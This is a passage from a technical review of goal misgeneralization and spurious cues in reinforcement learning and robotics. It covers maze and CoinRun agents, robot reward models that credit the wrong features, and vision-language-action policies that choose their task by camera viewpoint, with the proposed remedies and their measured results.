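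| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, no human choice | 65.42% |
| One human choice | 71.70% |

The approach suits cases where the training data does not determine what the designers meant, such as the maze with the red line and the yellow gem. But the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is too strong. The best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the scores do not show how often it missed because it died on the way. The paper also does not explain how ACE arrives at its two candidates. The 50 extra levels came without rewards, but somebody had already moved the coins in them.

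A language model can suggest which objects to move during training. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a simulated mouse in mazes with the cheese in or near the upper right corner. Two-thirds of the way through, they paused training, sent GPT-4 descriptions of the mouse's routes, and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified the problem that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The sample answer in the paper lists this among eight possible problems, including moving walls and larger mazes. The researchers pursued only the cheese problem, which they already knew about. It was also a published example of goal misgeneralization, so the 80% may overstate how well a language model would do with an unfamiliar robot.

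They then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze, recorded 158 runs, and had GPT-4 choose between the runs in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it for the last third of training. They kept the original mazes for this stage because the method is meant for cases where engineers cannot change the training environment or have no reward function for the changed one.

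With feedback from the reward model, the mouse did better in the test than with the ordinary reward for seven of the ten sizes of region in which the cheese's position varied during training, and about as well for the other three. There was no gain when the cheese was always in the corner. A reward model may be able to distinguish a mouse that pursues the cheese from one that heads for the corner, but it cannot correct the second if the two always behave alike in training. Even with better feedback, training therefore still needed levels in which the two would behave differently.

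GPT-4 was better at judging the task than at performing it. It solved only 10% of 50 mazes, though none needed more than three moves, but it correctly assessed whether a route reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases. Half of those routes reached it, so guessing would have been right about half the time, and GPT-4's feedback was useful but noisy.

### Knowing when to ask

Another option is to leave the agent's goal uncorrected and have it ask for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with coins in random places, and it chose the first agent's next action whenever that agent asked for help. The researchers compared methods by how often the agent got the coin when the mentor chose a given share of its actions.

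In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. This worked better than never asking, but most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of the level. One would expect this of an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal, since an agent that has learned to run right has no reason to be unsure about running past a coin.

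Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that learned what training levels look like and flagged anything unusual. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the scene than on the raw image, in which a coin takes up very few pixels. But asking the mentor for help at random times did about as well as the better detector, and significantly better than asking when the agent was unsure. The researchers suspect that random requests bring in the mentor before the agent has passed the coin.

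To find out how much better the decisions about when to ask for help could get, the researchers trained two more programs to make them, using the test levels themselves. Both far outperformed every other method. The program that received the raw image called the mentor in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received the agent's internal representation called more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%), and mostly near ledges, where many coins happened to be. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal representation does not include the coin at all. This may not be true of every CoinRun agent, since Langosco and colleagues had found that a visible coin slightly affected theirs. If an agent's representation does leave out the coin, a method that monitors only the agent's internal state cannot detect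 that the coin has moved.

### Using rare examples and experiments

Sometimes the evidence is already in the recordings, but too rare to have much effect on training. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. They trained several networks on the same data to estimate how good each action is, then trained more often on the recorded moments where the networks disagreed most. Wen and colleagues' driving method also gives extra weight to informative moments, but it assumes that the misleading cue is the driver's past actions, while disagreement between networks can reveal a misleading cue that nobody has suspected.

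In a simple traffic game, a yellow tile lit up whenever the vehicle ahead was stopped. Following the tile alone gave the correct action in 98% of the data, and only a few episodes showed the agent at the front of the queue at a red light. With ordinary sampling, training took four times as many steps with the tile as without it. Sampling by disagreement removed most of this delay.

Gupta and colleagues also combined 6,000 maze episodes that had the goal in the top right corner with 200 that had it in random places. Sampling by disagreement matched the best score of ordinary sampling in half the training steps, but their final scores were similar. The gain was larger in Enduro with the previous action displayed on the screen, where sampling by disagreement raised the best score by about 40%. Training this way on 70% of the recordings also beat ordinary training on all of them. However, when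 the team displayed the previous action in 20 Atari games, agents showed this kind of causal confusion in only a few.

Sampling by disagreement, like ALICE, works only if some of the recordings contradict the cue. An agent that can act in its environment may be able to create the missing examples. *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) finds that many reinforcement learning algorithms, including some with mathematical guarantees of efficient learning, become causally confused when they explore too little. It proposes an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by interacting with the environment, and reports that this strategy avoided confusion better than existing methods. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) similarly designs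 a reward that encourages an agent to intervene in ways that expose errors in its causal model.

Exploration, like DAgger, can expose only the cues that the agent's own actions can change. In the maze, for example, the mouse cannot move the cheese out of the corner, however thoroughly it explores.

### What a physical robot would need

All these methods need access to distinguishing situations, or some way to recognise one when it occurs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explicitly assumes that engineers can train in such situations once they have identified them, and suggests producing them with simulators or learned models of the world. In a maze program, an engineer can move the cheese by changing a number. For the coffee robot, a simulator would have to treat the cup and the bowl as separate objects and place them independently. A world model learned from recordings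 of the same kitchen might never show them apart. If a simulator leaves out the window, engineers cannot use it to discover that the robot chooses its task by the daylight.

Without a simulator, people would have to rearrange the kitchen by hand. The corner-maze agents trained for 200 million steps, which would take a robot about 230 days of continuous operation at ten actions per second. PLR also runs the agent on about two batches of candidate levels for every batch it trains on, which would bring the total to almost two years. A robot that starts from demonstrations might need far less practice, but the search would still select situations where it fails, and a real robot can break things when it fails.

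Estimating regret requires an estimate of how well the robot could have done. The maze researchers could calculate this exactly, but no program exists to do so for most household tasks. A person could show that a task is possible by doing it with the same robot in the same scene. This would avoid the problem in the key maze, where the agent rarely achieved a high score on its own, but each new arrangement would need its own demonstration.

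A robot that asks for help must be able to sense and internally represent the relevant change, and it must ask before it does any harm. A CoinRun agent that asks at the right-hand wall loses only some time, but a robot that asks after pouring coffee into the bowl has already made the mistake. A detector that also flags harmless changes, such as every unfamiliar tablecloth, would take up much of the supervisor's day.

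Finally, training requires a way to score the robot correctly in the new situation. The maze program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese, even in a layout that nobody anticipated. In a kitchen, a person could watch every attempt. Engineers could instead train a second network to recognise success, but that network could mistakenly learn to reward coffee poured next to the bowl.

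## Robot reward models that credit the wrong feature

It is hard to write a program that judges whether a robot has fed somebody properly, so preference-based reward learning uses people's judgements instead. People compare pairs of recorded robot runs and say which they prefer. Engineers train a network, called a reward model, to score the preferred runs higher, then use those scores as the reward for training a policy with reinforcement learning. If the reward model relies on a spurious cue, the reward is wrong, and even a policy that maximises it will fail at the task.

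### Two rewards that fit the same choices

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward r(τ) of a run τ is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and the probability that a person prefers run B to run A is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

When the two rewards are equal, the probability that B is chosen is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as B's reward increases relative to the other. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

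Suppose a robot is feeding a person, and we score only where the spoon ends up. Run A leaves it 20 cm in front of the mouth, run B leaves it 5 cm in front, and the person prefers B. One possible reward is minus the spoon's distance to the mouth, in units of 10 cm, which gives A −2 and B −0.5. Another is minus the spoon's position on a line through the head, in the same units, with positions in front of the mouth positive and those behind it negative. Both rewards give the same values for these runs, so under either one the probability of preferring B is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%.

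The two rewards agree on every comparison where the spoon stays in front of the mouth. But if the spoon ends up 30 cm behind the mouth, the first reward is −3 and the second is +3. A policy that maximises the second reward will move the spoon as far behind the person's head as it can.

### Accurate comparisons and failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that a real network made this mistake. They studied three simulated tasks: Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target; Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

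Each task had a known, correct reward function, which the researchers used to train an expert and to choose the better run in each pair. They varied the quality of the runs by replacing between 0% and 100% of the expert's actions with random ones. Their largest dataset contained all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 runs. The reward model received everything that the correct reward depends on, along with irrelevant "distractor" features. These included joint angles and speeds in Reacher, and the robot's joint angles and the position of the person's head in Feeding.

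The researchers tested each reward model on 1,770 comparisons between 60 new runs. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the correct reward.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Task success, learned reward | Task success, correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

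The learned rewards rated the failing policies above the successful ones, so poor reinforcement learning does not explain the failures. In Reacher, the failing policy had an average learned reward of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the successful policy. The failing arm folded up and spun very fast. High joint speeds were weakly correlated with high reward in the recorded runs, and the reward model extended this pattern to speeds that no recorded run had reached. In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head, because most recorded runs had approached from the front.

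### Did more preferences help?

Success in Feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. In Reacher it rose only from 4.0% to 10.0%, and in Itch Scratching from 0% to 1.3%. The data grew less than the number of comparisons did. The largest dataset had 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only about eight times as many runs, and all the runs came from the same expert with random actions mixed in.

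Removing distractors from Reacher improved performance almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help in Feeding, where the main problem was that the reward model misused a feature that matters to the task, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

Reward models also failed when they lacked necessary information. In a version of Feeding where the learned reward worked well, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time. Hiding the food from the reward model cut success to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. A policy trained on the correct reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information.

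Simulated human errors, such as random mistakes in 10% of the choices, lowered the policies' performance while the reward models' accuracy on comparisons stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. Larger networks did not reliably help. In the Itch Scratching task, performance improved sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether the robot had just made a successful scratch.

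### Why optimisation widens the gap

A held-out test measures how accurately a reward model scores runs like those in its training data. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, including states that no recorded run reached. If the reward model scores some of these states too high, the search is likely to find them.

Tien and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller reward network using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. The larger network was closer to the correct reward on states from the recorded runs (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on states that policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

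The researchers tried penalising policies for entering unfamiliar states, using a second network to estimate unfamiliarity. The policies exploited errors in that network too and performed even worse. The researchers also tried a method similar to DAgger. In each of 50 rounds, they collected ten runs from the latest policy, added comparisons involving those runs, and trained both the reward model and the policy further. The policy still performed badly, even though the reward model still predicted comparisons well. They describe this experiment as preliminary, so it does not rule out that better-chosen comparisons would help.

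### Opening the wrong drawer

Tien and colleagues' reward models took lists of measurements as input. Many newer reward models are built on vision-language models and score how well a video matches a written instruction, so engineers can use the same model for many tasks.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model called Robometer on a robot told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained a policy in simulation, using Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers instead used the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

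The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. After simulated training with Robometer, it did so in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% after training with the completion measure.

Engineers could easily miss this problem because success was rising and Robometer seemed accurate. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but this fell to 54% when the failure was a wrong-drawer run. Those runs made up only about 17% of failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

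To explain why both outcomes became more common, Luo and colleagues consider training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. The ideal result changes the probability of each run τ as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r(τ)/β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, which leaves an average of about 0.18 for all other failures. If every run received its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-drawer failures would become more common even though they score slightly below successes, because they score well above the other failures.

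The same reasoning gives engineers a test to run before training. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the wrong-object failures, and check whether the reward model scores these failures above the runs they would replace. In a cube-stacking task, Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong-cube stacking after training. The share of runs that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. Engineers can only test this way for wrong outcomes they have thought of.

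### Background, elapsed time and viewpoint

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward model would rely on background colour. In a simulated pushing task, all the preferred runs had a blue background and the others a grey one. In a second task, pushing an object past a wall, the colours were the other way round. When the researchers swapped the colours for testing, ordinary reward models chose the better run in only 23.3% of pairs in the first task and 11.3% in the second. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were relying mostly on the background.

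Elapsed time can also be a spurious cue, because a successful demonstration usually gets closer to its goal as it goes on. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models and general-purpose vision-language models on 1,117 videos of real robots, labelled to show progress and setbacks. None of the models tracked setbacks reliably. In videos with setbacks or unfinished tasks, nearly two thirds of the models gave scores that mostly followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. In one video, a robot putting books away knocked over the shelf. Only five of the nine models shown for that video lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended with higher scores than before the fall.

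A common test of reward models checks whether their scores rise in the order of the video frames. A dummy model that outputs only the elapsed time gets a perfect score. When comparing whole runs of a task, the best three models still picked the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. A model can therefore be good enough for selecting training videos but unsafe as a reward at every step.

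The evidence on how camera viewpoint affects reward models is mixed. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026), switching between two camera views of the same simulated run changed the scores of an existing reward model, ReWiND, by 18.5% and those of the paper's own model by 3.2%. *RARM* (2026) reports stable progress scores under artificial glare, a green tint, a black box over part of the image and a simulated camera tilt, but this test used a single successful run. Liang and colleagues found that most models used to compare two moments still indicated progress when the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. None of the models they tested had a way to indicate that the evidence was insufficient.

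Specialised training can make a success detector less reliable. *FailBench* (2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and compared general-purpose models with detectors fine-tuned to recognise robot failures. All five fine-tuned detectors that could be compared directly with their base models did worse than those models. The detectors may have learned features specific to their training videos, but the overall scores cannot show which features.

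### Changing the scene or asking for a reason

Luo and colleagues corrected the drawer reward by changing the video frames given to Robometer. After each simulated run, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its original position and rendered the frames again for scoring. In the new frames, a run that opened only the upper drawer appeared to have achieved nothing. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's completion measure. In the troublesome cube arrangement, wrong stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the resulting drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

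This remedy needs a simulator in which engineers can reset individual objects. It could also hide real damage, since a glass the robot knocked over would be upright again in the new frames. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) instead edits training images, changing backgrounds or adding and removing irrelevant objects while keeping the progress label unchanged.

Hwang and colleagues asked for a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method represents runs and reasons as vectors, and splits each run's reward into two parts:

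r(τ) = r_reason(τ) + r_rest(τ)

The first part comes from the component of the run's vector in the direction of the reason, and the second comes from everything else. Training favours having the first part, rather than the second, account for the person's choice. If the reason concerns size, a difference in colour should then affect the reward less.

In the background test, part of the improvement came from training one model on both tasks, whose colours were reversed. This raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7% in the first task and from 11.3% to 22.7% in the second. Adding reasons raised it to 79.3% and 90.0%. In another task, the robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and each size always had the same colour in training. When the colours were swapped, a model given reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons was 78.3% accurate, compared with 54.0% for a model without reasons. Extra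 comparisons without reasons brought little improvement. All the experiments were simulated, and a program supplied the reasons, so the results do not show how well the method copes with vague or mistaken explanations from people.

Choosing comparisons more carefully has had weaker results. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* tested this in small grid worlds. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves, so a reward model can mistake still water for a sign of reaching the goal. The proposed method selects the runs that should reveal most about the reward and ranks them all. In a task with lava to avoid, it averaged 17.65, compared with 8.70 for ordinary comparisons and 13.33 for a standard method that also selects informative pairs. In the simplest task, the ranking method averaged 18.13, while the standard method did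 worse than ordinary comparisons, at 7.33 against 12.90. Each average comes from five runs, and the researchers say the statistical evidence for their improvement is not particularly strong.

A robot can also ask about features that its demonstrations leave unclear. If a person never varied the height of a cup, for example, the robot cannot tell whether height is unimportant or the person did not think about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method that draws the person's attention to such a feature with a question in ordinary language, then collects more demonstrations. In a user study with a physical robot, these questions produced rewards closer to what people wanted than other ways of asking did. But asking whether a feature matters would not have exposed the error in Feeding. A person would rightly answer that the spoon's position matters, and the robot would still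 need an example showing that a spoon behind the head is worse than one at the mouth.

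## Robot arms that choose the task by camera angle

Vision-language-action models (VLAs), such as π0.5, control robots that can do many tasks, and a written instruction is supposed to determine which task the robot does. In some VLAs, the backbone, a model pretrained on images and text, outputs the movements directly. In others, a second network, called the action expert, computes the movements from the backbone's internal representations.

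Few laboratories can record enough demonstrations to train such a model, so many pool their recordings. Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a widely used collection, contains more than a million recorded runs. It consists of sub-datasets from different groups, each with its own robots, rooms, camera positions and tasks. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on OXE in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates the settings of two sub-datasets called Bridge and RT-1. They told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from Bridge, but all three consistently picked up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in RT-1.

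The researchers then produced the same kind of failure on a real arm with π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They fine-tuned the model on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. When they asked for the snack bag but gave the policy the left camera's view, it went for the tissue bag.

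### Measuring fragmentation

To find out how common such pairings might be, Xing and colleagues examined 27 of OXE's sub-datasets. They took the first frame of each run and used two pretrained vision networks to turn it into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. They define the diversity of a sub-dataset as

diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖a − b‖²)

where a and b are the lists for two randomly chosen images, and t determines how similar two images must be to count as alike. The exponential is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose a sub-dataset contains k equally common scenes that look nothing like one another. Two random images then show the same scene with probability 1/k, so the diversity is about k. The measure is roughly a count of distinct scenes.

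Disparity uses the same formula but takes the two images from different sub-datasets. It is high when few images in one sub-dataset resemble any in another.

Every OXE sub-dataset was far less diverse than the datasets used to train vision models. Even DROID, a recent sub-dataset recorded to be varied, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. The sub-datasets also barely overlapped. Nearly all show indoor tabletops, so no two are extremely different, but images from different sub-datasets rarely match closely. Xing and colleagues call this combination of low diversity within sub-datasets and high disparity between them "fragmentation."

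The instructions overlap just as little. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of sub-datasets (3.7%) share any task. A policy that recognises which laboratory it is in can therefore rule out most tasks without using the instruction.

### How much the camera reveals about the task

Xing and colleagues use mutual information to describe how closely the task u and the viewpoint v go together. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if there is only one possibility, 1 for two equally likely possibilities and 2 for four. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing the viewpoint reduces uncertainty about the task. They normalise it as follows:

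Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)]

The result is 0 if task and viewpoint are independent, and 1 if each fully determines the other.

Now suppose two sub-datasets of equal size have no tasks and no viewpoints in common, and that within each one every task is equally likely to appear from every viewpoint. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from, which is 1 bit, and nothing more. Uncertainty about the task is the average uncertainty within the sub-datasets plus 1 bit for not knowing which sub-dataset it is, and the same holds for the viewpoint. Substituting these into the formula gives

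Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets: H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

The table works through this case and some others, with all possibilities equally likely unless stated.

| Training data | I(u, v) | H(u) | H(v) | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task and one viewpoint in each sub-dataset | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two tasks and two viewpoints in each | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
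| One viewpoint in each, with a shared third task making up half of each | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Five tasks and one viewpoint in each | 1 | 3.32 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Ten tasks, each with its own viewpoint | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 1 |

Giving each sub-dataset two tasks and two viewpoints instead of one of each halves the normalised figure, but the viewpoint still provides 1 bit of information about the task. It narrows four possible tasks to two, and the policy needs the instruction to choose between them. Adding a task filmed by both the left and right cameras reduces what the camera reveals about the task, because footage from either camera could then show that camera's original task or the shared one.

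Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint when sub-datasets overlap. The limit falls to zero when every task and every viewpoint occurs in both sub-datasets. This cannot be right in general, because the formula ignores how often each task and viewpoint occurs. Suppose both sub-datasets contain the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints. In the first, 90% of recordings show task 1 and 90% come from the left camera; in the second, both shares are 10%. Task and viewpoint are independent within each sub-dataset. The formula gives a limit of zero, but the normalised mutual information across the combined data is 0.32. Engineers who want to break a link between camera and task therefore need more than a few examples of each combination.

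Mutual information measures how useful a shortcut would be, but a network may not take it. Xing and colleagues suggest that policies favour whichever input differs more sharply across the data, and they support this with a simple linear model. At the model's first training step, the weight on each input grows in proportion to how strongly that input varies with the action, so an input with a larger spread gains more weight. In OXE that input is the image, because instructions from different sub-datasets mostly describe similar actions such as picking up, placing and opening.

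Suppose the instruction is +1 or −1, the viewpoint is +3 or −3 with the same sign, and the correct action equals the instruction. Gradient descent from zero weights ends with a weight of 0.1 on the instruction and 0.3 on the viewpoint, so the viewpoint supplies 0.9 of the action and the instruction 0.1. If somebody swaps the cameras, the output for instruction +1 is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is close to the correct action for the other task, −1. If the viewpoint had been +1 or −1, the two inputs would have cancelled out after the swap, and the arm would have gone to a point midway between the targets.

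### More viewpoints can help or hurt

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulator with a robot arm. All ten tasks were to put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl started in a different place in each task, such as in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction named that place. For training, the researchers paired one set of starting places with one range of camera angles and a second set with another. They then tested the policies with the pairings swapped.

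Xing and colleagues trained three policies: MiniVLA, a small VLA; Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instruction; and π0, which had already learned from large robot datasets. All three relied less on camera angle to choose the task when the range of angles within each sub-dataset was wider or the two ranges were closer together. As the data improved, the policies first stopped going for the wrong place and only later began to succeed. Adding starting places helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, which Xing and colleagues attribute to its lack of instructions.

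The researchers chose the camera angles for each model to cover the range where its behaviour changed. The experiments show the direction of the effect for each model, but they cannot show which model is most robust or how much variety a new robot would need.

In one experiment, adding camera viewpoints made the policy worse. MiniVLA had learned ten tasks from two viewpoints, one for each group of five tasks. The researchers then trained a version in which each task had its own viewpoint, for ten in total. When they tested both versions on the same starting places and viewpoints, success with swapped pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. With two viewpoints, the camera angle reveals only which group a task belongs to, so the policy has to use the instruction or the bowl to tell which of the five it is. With ten, the camera angle alone identifies the task, and the normalised mutual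 information between viewpoint and task rises from 0.46 to 1.

Some of OXE's sub-datasets have this fault. In one from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and the robot's tasks changed over the same period, so background and task became linked. In the Language Table sub-dataset, by contrast, the lighting occasionally changed but had nothing to do with the task, and Xing and colleagues consider that variation harmless.

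### A third object to connect two cameras

On the real arm, Xing and colleagues tried to break the link between camera and bag by adding "bridge" data, their term for demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints. This data does not include the combinations used in the test, such as the snack bag from the left camera. The policy still has to generalize from the third object to follow the instruction for the two bags.

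They also tried to repair the original recordings without filming anything new. They used ZeroNVS, a network that estimates how a scene would look from another viewpoint, to generate a right-hand view of every left-hand image and a left-hand view of every right-hand image. The two bags then appeared from both sides, although half of the images were synthetic.

People watched videos of the trials and scored each one for shortcut behaviour. A trial scored 1 if the robot clearly went for the wrong object, 0.5 if it hesitated or aimed between the two objects, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded.

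| Training data for π0 | Average shortcut score | Success rate with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Both changes helped considerably. If each of the two swapped pairings had ten trials, the gap between the third object and the synthetic views is only four trials, so it is uncertain which helped more. Using a real third object also requires recording more demonstrations, and the result could depend on how many.

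Xing and colleagues used object swapping for a harder case, in which the object, the camera and the background all went together. Their arm had learned to handle a banana on a yellow tablecloth in the left camera's view, and a watermelon on a bare table in the right camera's view. A program altered the recordings in three steps:

1. It found the outline of the target object in each image, cut it out and filled in the background.
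2. It pasted the other object into the same place, so that the recorded arm movement still led to the target.
3. It put the original object back somewhere else in the scene as a distraction.

With this change, the shortcut score on the real arm fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. It also fell in SIMPLER, where the unaltered policy had scored 1.0 and completely ignored instructions in the swapped scenes. Because the researchers used a simplified version of the cutting and pasting in SIMPLER, they measured only which object the robot went for, not how often it finished the task. The method keeps the recorded arm movements, so the new object has to be one that the same movement could pick up.

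None of these experiments altered a dataset as large as OXE, and Xing and colleagues name the computation required and visual artefacts as obstacles. *OXE-AugE*, a 2026 paper, has since produced more than 4.4 million altered runs from OXE by changing the robot arms and grippers. Fine-tuning on them raised the success rates of π0 and another VLA by 24–45% on real combinations of arm and gripper that were new to the policies. This is evidence that augmentation can work at this scale, but better performance on a new gripper does not show whether a policy has stopped choosing its task by the scenery. The mixture of real and generated images also matters, and *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate problem.

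### The same demonstrations, different models

Gerigk and colleagues compared models instead of varying the data as Xing and colleagues did. They trained seven models on the same demonstrations of two LIBERO tasks, each shown from its own viewpoint, and repeated this with small, medium and large differences between the viewpoints. Their shortcut rate is the share of trials with swapped viewpoints in which the robot attempts the task that was paired with the viewpoint in training. In LIBERO, they counted a shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the wrong bowl position when it first closed.

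π0 and π0.5 took the shortcut almost every time when the viewpoints were far apart. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did. To find out whether the backbone was responsible, Gerigk and colleagues replaced SmolVLA's backbone with three others. The PaliGemma backbone, which π0 also uses, made the policy the most prone to shortcuts. A backbone called Qwen2.5-VL had the best scores of the group on general vision-and-language benchmarks, but the robot policy built on it had a high shortcut rate and a low success rate. Neither the size of a backbone nor its general ability predicted how the policy would behave.

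With the viewpoints far apart, SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of zero, but it succeeded in only 10% of trials with the pairings swapped, compared with 62% with the familiar pairings. It completed neither task in the other 90% of swapped trials, which looks more like a capability failure than use of a shortcut. An engineer who compared models by shortcut rate alone would miss this failure.

### Finding the shortcut inside the network

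Running a robot hundreds of times to count shortcuts is slow, so Gerigk and colleagues looked for a sign of the problem in the model's internal state. A VLA processes its inputs in a series of layers. In each layer, the action tokens, which will become the action, use attention to collect information from the image, the instruction and one another. Gerigk and colleagues averaged the action tokens in the final layer to get a single point, h.

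They first calculated the average point for each of the two familiar pairings. For a swapped pairing, one of these averages shares its task (c_task) and the other shares its viewpoint (c_cue). The action margin measures which of them h is closer to:

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

Suppose the two averages are 10 units apart. If h is 2 units from the same-task average and 8 from the same-viewpoint average, the margin is −0.6 and the policy is probably following the instruction. If the distances are swapped, the margin is +0.6 and the policy is probably following the camera angle. Gerigk and colleagues used only the first moment of each run, before different movements could lead the policies into different situations.

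Across 21 combinations of seven models and three viewpoint differences, the action margin and the shortcut rate had a Kendall's tau of 0.83. This statistic is based on how often, in a pair of combinations, the one with the higher margin also has the higher shortcut rate. It is 1 if the two orders always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. The result is strong, but the 21 combinations are not fully independent because each model appears three times. They also all involve the same two tasks and the same kind of cue.

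The researchers then used the action margin to trace how the viewpoint affects the action. They used a test called attention knockout, which stops the action tokens from collecting information from one source, such as the image, at one layer. If the margin falls, that source had been pushing the policy towards the shortcut, and if it rises, towards the instructed task.

The tests covered π0, SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1, a version of SmolVLA with an older backbone. In the early layers of all three, the image pushed the action towards the camera-angle shortcut. In SmolVLA, the most robust of the three, information from the instruction largely reversed this push in later layers. In the other two, the instruction's effect was weak or went in the wrong direction.

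### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues concluded that training should give the instruction more influence. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the model's processed images alone. During training, the classifier adjusts itself to make fewer mistakes. A "gradient reversal" step flips the sign of the correction before it reaches the part of the model that processes the images, so that part changes in whatever way makes the classifier's job harder. The total training loss is

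L = L_action + w × L_task

where L_action is the error in predicting the expert's movements, L_task is the classifier's error, and w sets the strength of the scrubbing. The part that processes the images receives the L_task correction with its sign reversed.

The method resembles the adversary that Wen and colleagues used to discourage copying of past actions, but Gerigk and colleagues do not claim that theirs removes the misleading information. After training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the processed images. They argue that the method works because the way the images encode the task keeps changing during training, so the rest of the model cannot learn to rely on it, while the instruction stays the same and is easier to learn from.

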